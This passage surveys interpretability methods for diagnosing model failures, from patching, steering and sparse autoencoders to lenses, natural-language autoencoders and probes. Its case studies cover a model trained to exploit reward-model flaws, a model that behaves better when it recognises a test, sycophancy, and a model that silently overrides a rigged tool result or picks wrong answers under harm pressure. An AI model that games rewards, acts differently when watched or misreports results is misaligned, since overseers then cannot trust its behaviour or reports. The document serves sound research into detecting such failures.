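Path patching tests how one component, A, directly affects a later component, B. The input to each component is a sum of earlier contributions, so an investigator can replace A's contribution to B's input and leave it unchanged everywhere else. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as extending patching from components to the connections between them.

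In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used path patching to map how the smallest GPT-2 model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to influence "name mover" heads, which put most of their attention on "Mary" and copy it to the output. When Zhang and Nanda searched for the same circuit with ordinary patching, by corrupting the second "John", they found at most one of the three main name movers. They concluded that recovering the full circuit had required both path patching and extensive inspection by hand.

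### Steering

Patching replaces an activation with one that the model produced on another input. Steering adds something to it:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

where *h* is the activation, *v* is a direction and *α* is a strength that the experimenter chooses. One common way to find *v* is to average the difference in activations over many contrast pairs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, did this with prompts that contained an instruction, such as to avoid commas, and copies of the same prompts without it. They took the direction from an instruction-tuned Llama model, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and added it to the base model from which it was made.

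They scored the result much like a patch:

(steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (tuned accuracy − base accuracy)

In the 3-billion-parameter model, the score peaked in the middle-to-late layers for all six instructions studied. The other instructions in the test set were left out because their directions were too weak to use.

A successful steering experiment shows that adding the direction is enough to change the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction to produce that behaviour, because the experimenter can set *α* well beyond anything the model produces by itself. Large values can also damage unrelated abilities.

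### Searching thousands of components

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every pair of prompts. A medium-sized GPT-2 has 384 heads but 24,576 MLP output neurons, and current models have far more. Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient, the rate at which the measured output changes as an activation changes:

change in *m* ≈ (*a*(clean) − *a*(corrupted)) · ∂*m*/∂*a*

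Here *m* is the measure, such as the logit difference, *a* is the component's activation, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. If a neuron's activation is 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, and *m* rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the predicted effect is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.0. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component at once, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of components.

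The estimate assumes a constant slope between the two activations. If a later neuron responds only above a threshold and its input starts below it, the slope there is zero, so the formula predicts no effect even if a real patch would switch the neuron on. If the response rises steeply and then levels off, the formula overestimates the effect. Refined versions reduce these errors by using gradients from several points between the two activations.

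Mueller and colleagues note that the method is not strictly causal, because it doesn't involve changing the activation and observing the result. It is best used to shortlist candidates for exact patching.

### How the choices change the answer

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the results of patching depend on choices that can look like technical details. One of their test cases was a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Meng's team corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its subject, such as the Eiffel Tower. They concluded that the model recalls facts mainly in its middle MLP layers, at the subject's last token.

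When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment but swapped one subject for another instead of adding noise, the clear peak in the MLP layers largely disappeared. Across their variations, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

They suspect that noise disrupts the network in ways that normal text does not, and the sentences about John and Mary provide some evidence. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that direct the name movers gave a recovery of 1.04 after a name swap but only 0.49 after noise, so the same heads could look fully or only partly responsible depending on the type of corruption.

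Which word the investigator corrupts also affects the results. Changing "Mary" and the first "John" reveals all three name movers with almost every technique, while changing the second "John" misses most of them.

The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion. In Zhang and Nanda's tests with noise, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times the total at its middle tokens when they measured the probability of the right answer, but 0.77 times when they measured the logit difference. Changes in probability are hard to compare because they depend on the starting point. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

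Measuring probability can also miss components that make the answer worse. One attention head in GPT-2 makes the right name less likely, but after the swap that name's average probability was already down to 0.03, so it could barely fall further and the head didn't stand out from the rest.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when a patch restores nothing. In the Paris example, a patch that erased all the model's information about both cities could leave them equally likely. The logit difference would then rise from −2.0 to 0, a recovery of 0.33. Checking the two logits separately makes this easy to catch. Accuracy is a poor guide in an exploratory search, because a patch that moves the difference from −2.0 to −0.5 has a real effect but leaves "Rome" as the answer.

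Finally, results depend on the size of the component. Meng's team restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers together gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as restoring one layer at a time and adding up the effects. The layers may do something jointly that none can do alone, so the peak reflects the effect of the whole window, not just the layer at its centre. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large parts of the network and moving to smaller ones. A whole layer is quick to test, but it does so many jobs that finding it responsible explains little.

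### Tracing many components together

If components work jointly, it makes sense to test them in groups, but there are more than 700 trillion ways to choose 10 heads from 144. The simplest shortcut, top-*k* selection, ranks components by their individual effects and takes the top *k*. Greedy selection repeatedly adds the component that helps most when combined with those already chosen, which takes far more runs than top-*k*.

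Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, turned the choice into a problem that gradient descent can solve. They gave each component a dial *m* between 0 and 1, which mixes its own output with the one saved from the other prompt:

output used = (1 − *m*) × own output + *m* × saved output

An optimiser adjusts all the dials together to minimise

1 / (1 + effect) + *λ*₁ Σ*m* + *λ*₂ Σ*m*(1 − *m*)

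The first term shrinks as the combined effect on the behaviour grows. The second penalises using many components. The third is a penalty that is largest when a dial is at 0.5 and zero when it is at 0 or 1, which pushes each component towards being fully included or fully excluded. Yan and colleagues strengthen both penalties as the search proceeds and stop when few enough dials remain above 0.5.

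On a gender-bias test with the medium GPT-2, the method selected a set of 20% of the heads that had an effect of 0.218, compared with 0.201 for top-*k* and 0.224 for greedy selection. The method's search took about a minute and a half, top-*k* nearly three minutes, and greedy selection almost six hours. But when Yan and colleagues selected 10% of the heads in a small Llama model on the same test, top-*k* found a set with a larger effect than the method did.

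The results for neurons look far more impressive but are harder to interpret. With at most 5% of the medium GPT-2's neurons, top-*k* reached an effect of 103 and the new method reached 68 million. These numbers use the same ratio as the nurse example. Vig and colleagues had found that changing the profession to "man" or "woman" had an average effect of about 116 in that model, so 68 million can't be the part of that effect carried by the neurons. The optimiser mixes activations from two prompts, and it has probably found a combination that neither prompt would produce and that drives the output to an extreme.

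The set with the largest effect may be useful for controlling the model, but an investigator diagnosing a failure would do better to look for the smallest set that reproduces the natural effect. Yan and colleagues say their algorithm can also search for the smallest set that reaches a target.

### Where a behaviour originates

Activation patching can show that an attention head is important to a behaviour without showing that the behaviour originates there. The head may only pass on a signal that earlier neurons produced, so a developer who retrains the head might leave the source untouched.

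Sun and colleagues address this with weight patching, which requires two versions of a model, such as a base model and its instruction-tuned successor. They give both versions the same prompt, copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model, and measure how far this moves the base model towards the tuned one. Their yardstick *F* is the similarity between the model's activation at a chosen layer and the steering direction for the instruction. The score is again a recovery, averaged over many prompts:

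(*F*(patched) − *F*(base)) / (*F*(tuned) − *F*(base))

For comparison, they also copied activations from the tuned model into the base model. If a component scores high when they copy its activation but low when they copy its weights, it probably relays a signal that originates elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues' main example was an instruction to answer in capital letters, tested on the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Copying activations identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of those heads in the tuned model sharply reduced its performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. The early neurons had strong effects in both tests. The researchers conclude that early neurons are a likely source of the behaviour, that middle-layer heads gather and route the signal, and that later neurons turn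 it into text.

Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supply the 20 most important heads and compared them with the neurons found by weight patching. The two lists overlapped by about 35% on average across the six instructions, with similar results in all three Llama models they examined. This supports the account less well than the causal tests do, because the tracing score also depends on how much tuning changed each neuron's weights. Neurons with large changes therefore tend to rank high on both lists, and some overlap is to be expected. Weight patching may also understate the role of heads, because they copied only two of each head's four sets of weights and left out the two that many models share between heads.

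Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient estimate, which multiplies each weight's change by the slope of *F*, reduced these times to 6 seconds and 28 seconds. In the smaller model, 80% of the estimate's top 1,000 neurons matched the exact results, compared with 49% in the larger model.

Weight patching suits recurring failures that an update made worse. If a model used to decline to name papers that don't exist but usually makes them up after retraining, its developer could copy weights from the new version into the old one, one component at a time, and see which components reproduce the failure. The method finds only components that the retraining changed, so a component with the same weights in both versions will score zero even if the failure depends heavily on it.

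## Reading what the responsible components represent

Patching can identify a layer, an attention head or a few hundred neurons that a recurring failure depends on, but it doesn't show what those parts represent. Suppose changing one layer's activation at the chemist's name stops a model from inventing a fifth paper. That activation could represent the chemist's fame, field or nationality, or part of a possible title, and a developer trying to fix the problem needs to know which. Researchers have built several tools that turn activations into something readable, but these tools produce different kinds of errors.

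### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes in one activation and produces a short list of active features. Researchers started using it because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that spans many neurons.

The encoding and reconstruction steps are

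*f* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Df* + *c*

Here *h* is the activation, *E* and *D* are matrices of weights, *b* and *c* are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *f* has one entry per feature and is usually much longer than *h*. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, so *ĥ* is an attempt to rebuild the activation by adding up the directions of the active features. In the standard version, training minimises

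‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ*f*

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises heavy use of features, which pushes most entries of *f* to zero, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

For the chemist's name, the output might be three or four strongly active features out of two million. The features are unlabeled, so an investigator or a language model reads the passages on which each one is most active and guesses what they have in common. The guess can easily be wrong for weaker activations. For example, a feature whose top twenty passages all concern Nobel laureates may also activate weakly on mentions of anyone with a title.

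The reconstruction is also incomplete. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a significant error that shows no sign of going away, so the cause of a failure could lie in the part the features leave out.

A dictionary of features can also lack the one needed to explain a failure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected them.

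### From active features to responsible ones

A feature can be strongly active in every failed run and still have no effect on the result. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) addressed this problem at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. OpenAI researchers had previously compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples). They ranked features by how much their activation differed between the two versions, then steered the model with the top-ranked features to see which changed its behaviour.

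Steering with a feature requires sampling and grading many completions, which is impractical for millions of features, so only the top-ranked ones were tested. But the features that change most may not cause the behaviour, and the real cause may rank too low to be tested. The method also requires two closely related versions of a model, only one of which misbehaves.

Latent attribution ("latent" is another word for a feature) needs only the misbehaving model and some prompts that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. For each prompt, the researchers sample a bad completion *C* and a good completion *C′*. They then estimate how much less likely *C* would have been if a given feature had stayed at its average level. The exact quantity is

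Δ*L* = *L*(*a* · *d* ← *ā* · *d*) − *L*(*a* · *d*)

where *a* is the activation at one token of the prompt, *d* is the feature's direction, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *L* is the loss, the negative logarithm of the completion's probability. The arrow means "replaced by", so this is a mean ablation of one feature. As in attribution patching, a first-order formula avoids a separate run for every feature by using a gradient:

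*δ* = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The first bracket is the slope of the loss along the feature's direction, and the second is how far the feature is above its average. If the slope is −0.4, the feature's value is 3.0 and its average is 0.5, then *δ* is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0. Removing the feature would raise the loss by about 1.0, making the bad completion about 2.7 times less likely.

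The researchers average *δ* over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the same score for the good completion, and average the difference over many pairs. If the slope for the good completion is +0.1, its score is −0.25 and the difference is 1.25. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations on that prompt are identical and only the slopes differ. Comparing those activations would show no difference, which is why the older ranking needed a second model.

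A steep gradient identifies a feature that could produce the completion, even if the feature was inactive on this prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing multiply the gradient by the feature's activation, which favours features that probably did contribute. For the same reason, they recommend using completions that the model produced instead of ones that someone wrote for it. Their method, like attribution patching, gives a poor estimate where the gradient isn't roughly constant.

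They tried the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Using 35 pairs of completions for the first model and 148 for the second, they selected the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. They then subtracted each feature in the misbehaving model or added it to a well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the results.

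In both cases, more of these features could steer the models towards or away from the bad behaviour than in the top 100 ranked by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. A score designed to estimate causal effect should produce this result, but the steering tests confirm it separately. The researchers expect ranking by activation difference to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many behaviours at once.

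Many of the top features for the first model looked sinister. The output words closest to their directions included "outrage" for the first feature, "murdering" for the second, "fraudulent" for the fourth and "satan" for the fourteenth. Surprisingly, the same feature came first for both models. It was also the strongest for steering, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature because it was most active on long, heated political commentary and strengthening it produced aggressive, incendiary text.

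Flattering a user and recommending violence look like separate failures, so a developer would probably have investigated them separately. The steering results alone are weak evidence of a shared cause, because steering a model hard enough towards extreme language might raise both scores even if the two failures normally have different causes. The attribution scores are better evidence, since they come from completions that the models produced without steering.

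### Attribution graphs

Latent attribution estimates how much each feature affects the output, but not how the features affect one another. An attribution graph estimates both. The investigator supplies a prompt and the output to be explained, and gets a diagram whose nodes are active features at particular layers and positions. Each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another or to the output, again estimated from gradients. The investigator removes the weak arrows and follows the rest back towards the prompt.

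Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph to study why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored what its tools returned. They gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active as the model read the problem, before it called the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the "ends in 91" features had more influence. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model never processed the tool's number.

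Any computation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no readable node in the graph. Most versions of the graph also hold the attention weights fixed, so they can show what a head carried forward but not why it attended to a particular token. Each graph explains only one output. A hundred wrong answers could follow several different routes, and one graph doesn't show how common its route is.

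### Lenses

A lens describes an activation in words from the model's vocabulary, so nobody has to label features. The simplest is the logit lens, which treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and converts it directly into a score for every token. This works well in late layers but poorly in early ones, where the network represents the same information along different directions.

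Anthropic's researchers introduced a correction in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens estimates what a middle-layer activation would tend to make the model write, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, it records how much each number in the final layer's vector would change after a tiny change to each number in the middle layer's. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

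*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

over a thousand prompts, all positions *t*, and every position *t′* from *t* onwards. To read an activation, they apply

lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*J*(ℓ)*h*))

where *U* is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into logits and norm is its usual rescaling step. An activation goes in and a ranked list of tokens comes out. Averaging over many prompts separates what the activation generally disposes the model to write from what it happens to do in one sentence.

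An older alternative, the tuned lens, learns a conversion for each layer by training it to match the model's final output. Anthropic's researchers found that it tends to show the answer early, in place of the intermediate steps that an investigator would want to see when looking for the source of an error. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the tuned lens may show "Paris" without first showing "France".

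In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced that direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

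However, the lens covers only a small part of an activation. When the researchers split their representations of concepts in two, the part that the lens can describe accounted for 6–7% of the variance. Swapping only that part succeeded in 59% of trials, while swapping only the remainder succeeded in 5%. The small part evidently matters most for what the model can report, but the model also uses the rest. When it had to continue a passage in the past tense, it did so correctly without "past" appearing in the lens. The word appeared only when the question asked about the timing of the events. So the network may still be using a concept that an investigator doesn't find with the lens.

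Other errors come from how the lens is built. The basic lens can name only concepts that are single tokens, and its output in roughly the first third of the network is mostly noise. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, reports replicating the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Its author expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses, but also to miss important things, raise many false alarms and not help in some investigations.

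Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the noise to some token positions with very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. In their preliminary tests, the lens identified the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably.

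### Natural language autoencoders

An investigator with a ranked list of words still has to work out how they fit together. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". Anthropic's researchers have therefore trained models to write the description themselves.

The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training adjusts both to minimise

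‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. The finished systems recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This formula does not require the description to make sense. In early experiments, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers now begin by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and they test whether the finished descriptions contain a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on their ordinary meaning.

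In the rigged tool case, the descriptions had suggested the explanation before the researchers drew the graph. They indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and was returning to that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

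Inferences like this need caution because the descriptions often contain false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and a claim that recurred across neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could read, and couldn't check claims about what the model was "thinking" in the same way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can trace a sentence back to a particular part of the activation.

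Researchers can test a description by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

For the model that exploited reward-model flaws, AI agents acting as auditors could use the method to identify the root cause even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help them. The choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

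Another limit is the amount of computation required. Training the pair for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, after the initial training on summaries. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Many agent runs are far longer, so investigators have to choose which activations to describe.

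### Neurons or features?

Sparse autoencoders and the graphs built on them rest on the assumption that single neurons are the wrong unit to study. The standard example of why is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2026, several groups challenged this assumption. If they are right, an investigator who traces a failure to particular neurons could interpret those neurons without first training a second network to translate them.

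*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and traced circuits with neurons alone. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that researchers had misdiagnosed superposition. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, blames the confusing neurons of that early image model on its architecture and on weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis.

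Part of the disagreement over how many concepts a neuron represents comes from whether one looks at its inputs or its output. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so its effect can be simple even when varied inputs activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a Llama neuron that is active both for a password-cracking program and for the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

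Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether such neurons are useful. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

The sceptics' main objection is about how many neurons are needed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of a Qwen model selected for each token, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong contributor inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5%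 in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

Both sides can be right about what they measured, because each neuron may be readable while the thousands involved in a single token are too many to follow. The number of neurons is less of a problem for diagnosis than it sounds, because an investigator with a good contrast pair needs to read only the neurons that behave differently between the two prompts. There may still be many of these. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts.

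In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another forum contributor, testingthewaters (2026), raises the question of which prompts researchers use. People want interpretability partly to explain behaviour in unexpected situations, and a neuron that has one role on ordinary text may have another on the rare inputs that trigger a failure. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes.

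### How much understanding a diagnosis needs

The choice between neurons and features matters less if the goal isn't to understand the whole network. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that partial understanding is often enough, and that researchers should judge a method by whether it solves a concrete task, not by how accurately it reconstructs activations.

The leading example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders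 did no better.

DeepMind's team therefore recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, steering the model or reading its written reasoning, and turning to complex ones only when those fail. To check an explanation, an investigator should use it to make a prediction that could prove false, for instance that a small change to the prompt will stop the behaviour. The team still values sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for. On this view, an investigator who already suspects that a famous name triggers the invented papers should build contrast pairs, and one with no idea of the cause should browse the autoencoder's features.

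*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the two goals don't coexist for long. If researchers must beat simple baselines to justify their methods, they will keep the methods that improve a score, whether or not those methods produce understanding.

In the Sonnet case, the missing understanding would matter to an auditor who wants to know how often the model would misbehave outside a test. That auditor needs to be sure that the subtraction removed only the awareness of being tested. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty, because the steering may itself have caused some of the bad behaviour. The 8% may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the model can misbehave.

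## When the network has the right information but does not act on it

When a model invents a fifth paper for a chemist, it may have no information about how many papers the chemist wrote. Or its activations may contain a clear sign that it can't name a fifth, but it produces a title anyway. The user sees the same false reference in both cases. Access to a catalogue would supply missing information, but a model that doesn't use the information it already has may not use the catalogue either.

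### Decoding, then patching

A two-part test can separate these cases. The investigator starts by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations. A linear probe has the form

*p*(*v* | *h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation, *v* is a possible value of the fact, and *W* and *b* are numbers that the investigator fits to labelled examples. If the probe finds the right value in runs where the model answered wrongly, that value was available in the activation.

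Probes sometimes succeed by relying on irrelevant cues, such as a phrase that happens to appear with one label. Investigators therefore test them on scenarios not used for fitting, and fit another probe to randomly shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance. Even a probe that passes both checks provides only correlational evidence.

The next step is an activation patch. The investigator copies an activation into the failing run from a run in which the information affected the answer as it should, often because the prompt stated it outright. If the answer changes, later layers can respond to information at that location, and the signal in the failing run was probably too weak or overridden by a competing one. If the probe is accurate but the patch does nothing, later layers evidently don't rely on that location, and may not use the information at all.

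A patch late in the network may simply copy the finished answer. One way to guard against this is to copy the same activation into a prompt where the information shouldn't matter and check that the output barely changes.

### Hidden constraints

If someone wants to wash their car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 14 models on 100 scenarios of this kind, in which an obvious cue points to one answer and an unstated constraint rules it out.

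Each scenario has four versions. "Active" is the original. In "Removed", the constraint no longer applies, for example because the car is already at the car wash. "Explicit" adds a sentence stating the constraint, and a control version adds a neutral sentence of similar length to test whether any extra text helps. The Removed version matters because a model that always recommends driving would get the original question right without working anything out.

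Seven models applied constraints too readily. Llama-4 was right on 79.2% of Active prompts but only 50.5% of Removed ones. Five models, including Qwen3-14B, had similar scores on both. Two models applied constraints too rarely, both from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS family. The larger scored 68.6% on Active prompts and 87.2% on Removed ones. Stating the constraint usually helped more than the neutral sentence did. Llama-4 scored 92.6% with the constraint stated and 63.2% with the neutral sentence, but for Gemini 3 Pro the difference was only 2 points.

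Li and colleagues then examined the activations of Qwen3-14B and the smaller GPT-OSS model. They applied three measures, which they call knowledge, symmetry and routing, before patching activations from the Explicit prompt into the Active one.

| Measure | What it measures | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How often a probe can tell whether the constraint applies | 94.5% | 88.0% |
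| Symmetry | Difference in the probe's accuracy between Active and Removed prompts | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Routing | Correlation between the strength of the probe's signal and the right answer's lead | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair | Change in the right answer's lead after the patch | +6.38 | −0.07 |

The lead is the difference in log-probability between the right answer and the tempting one, so an increase of 6.38 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 590. The same patch changed Qwen's lead on Removed prompts by only −0.84, which suggests that it didn't push the model towards the constraint in every situation. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it in the decision.

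For Qwen, this is causal evidence that the later layers respond to the patched state, but weaker evidence of a repair. The right answer was already ahead by 1.40 on average before the patch, so the average change doesn't show how many wrong answers became right. The patch also replaced everything at the prompt's final token. Li and colleagues describe a control that takes the activation from a different scenario, but report no result for it.

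The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is only a correlation, and it may not mean much. The probe was already 82% accurate at layer 2, where the network has done little processing, so it may partly have detected differences in wording between the Active and Removed prompts. If so, the network had less knowledge to route than the 88% suggests. The patch also covered only one layer and one position, so the constraint could affect the decision through others.

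Prompting didn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues tried four prompting methods on ten models, including asking for step-by-step reasoning and for a list of preconditions. On average, the methods raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on Active prompts but lowered it by more than 40 points on Removed prompts. The models had started to mention the constraint whether or not it applied.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

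Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a similar failure further into the network in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*. They collected 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question followed a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The model often picked the wrong letter instead of refusing.

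That score is close to chance. A model that recognised the right answer and reliably withheld it would score near zero, so the score alone is a reason to doubt that the model was following a careful plan to mislead.

Goel and colleagues checked whether the harmful context changed which answer the model treated as true. They used a "correct answer" feature, which is normally active on the right option. Under harm pressure its activation fell, but it was still higher on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. They did not explain the other 7%. This evidence is correlational, like evidence from a probe, but it makes a general loss of knowledge unlikely.

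The error must have started at or before the attention heads that normally select the answer, rather than in a later layer that flipped a correct choice. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, these heads find the right option and carry its letter forward. If a later layer had flipped the answer, the heads would still have put more attention on the right option, but they often put more on the wrong one.

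An attention head computes a query vector at the position that receives information and a key vector at each position that could supply it. The attention score is the dot product of the two, *q* · *k*, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Queries and keys are sums of contributions from features, so the score splits into one term for each pairing of a query feature with a key feature. Normally, the pairing of a "need a multiple-choice answer" query feature with a "correct answer" key feature raises the score of the right option.

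Under harm pressure, a "refuse and redirect" feature becomes active in the query. On ordinary text, this feature is active when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. It lowers the attention score when paired with "harm detection" features in the keys, with an effect 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Pairing it with the "correct answer" feature had a negligible effect. The correct option therefore seems to lose attention because it looks harmful, not because it is correct.

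Steering provides the causal evidence. When Goel and colleagues turned down the refuse-and-redirect feature, accuracy returned to 93%. Turning it down only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same result, which ties the effect to attention and not to something else the feature does. (This 93% and the earlier one needn't refer to the same questions.)

The other half of the mechanism is less certain. Making the wrong option look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, as the explanation predicts. Making the right option look less harmful should also have helped, but it didn't do so consistently. The researchers suggest that the model's assessment of harm may be spread over many features and layers, so that turning down one feature leaves the rest in place. They also found that the refusal feature interacts with parts of the activations that their features don't capture. They present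 the study as preliminary.

The base model, which Anthropic had not yet trained to act as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. The failure therefore arose in later training, but the experiments don't show whether that training created the mechanism or extended one that already existed.

### A familiar name switches off "I can't answer"

The chemist's fifth paper involves a different competition, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for known people and known answers suppress them.

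When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model didn't recognise the name, the default stayed on, and the model said it couldn't find a record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the known-answer features suppressed the default and the model answered "Basketball". To test this account, they turned up the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport. Turning the same features down in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model express uncertainty.

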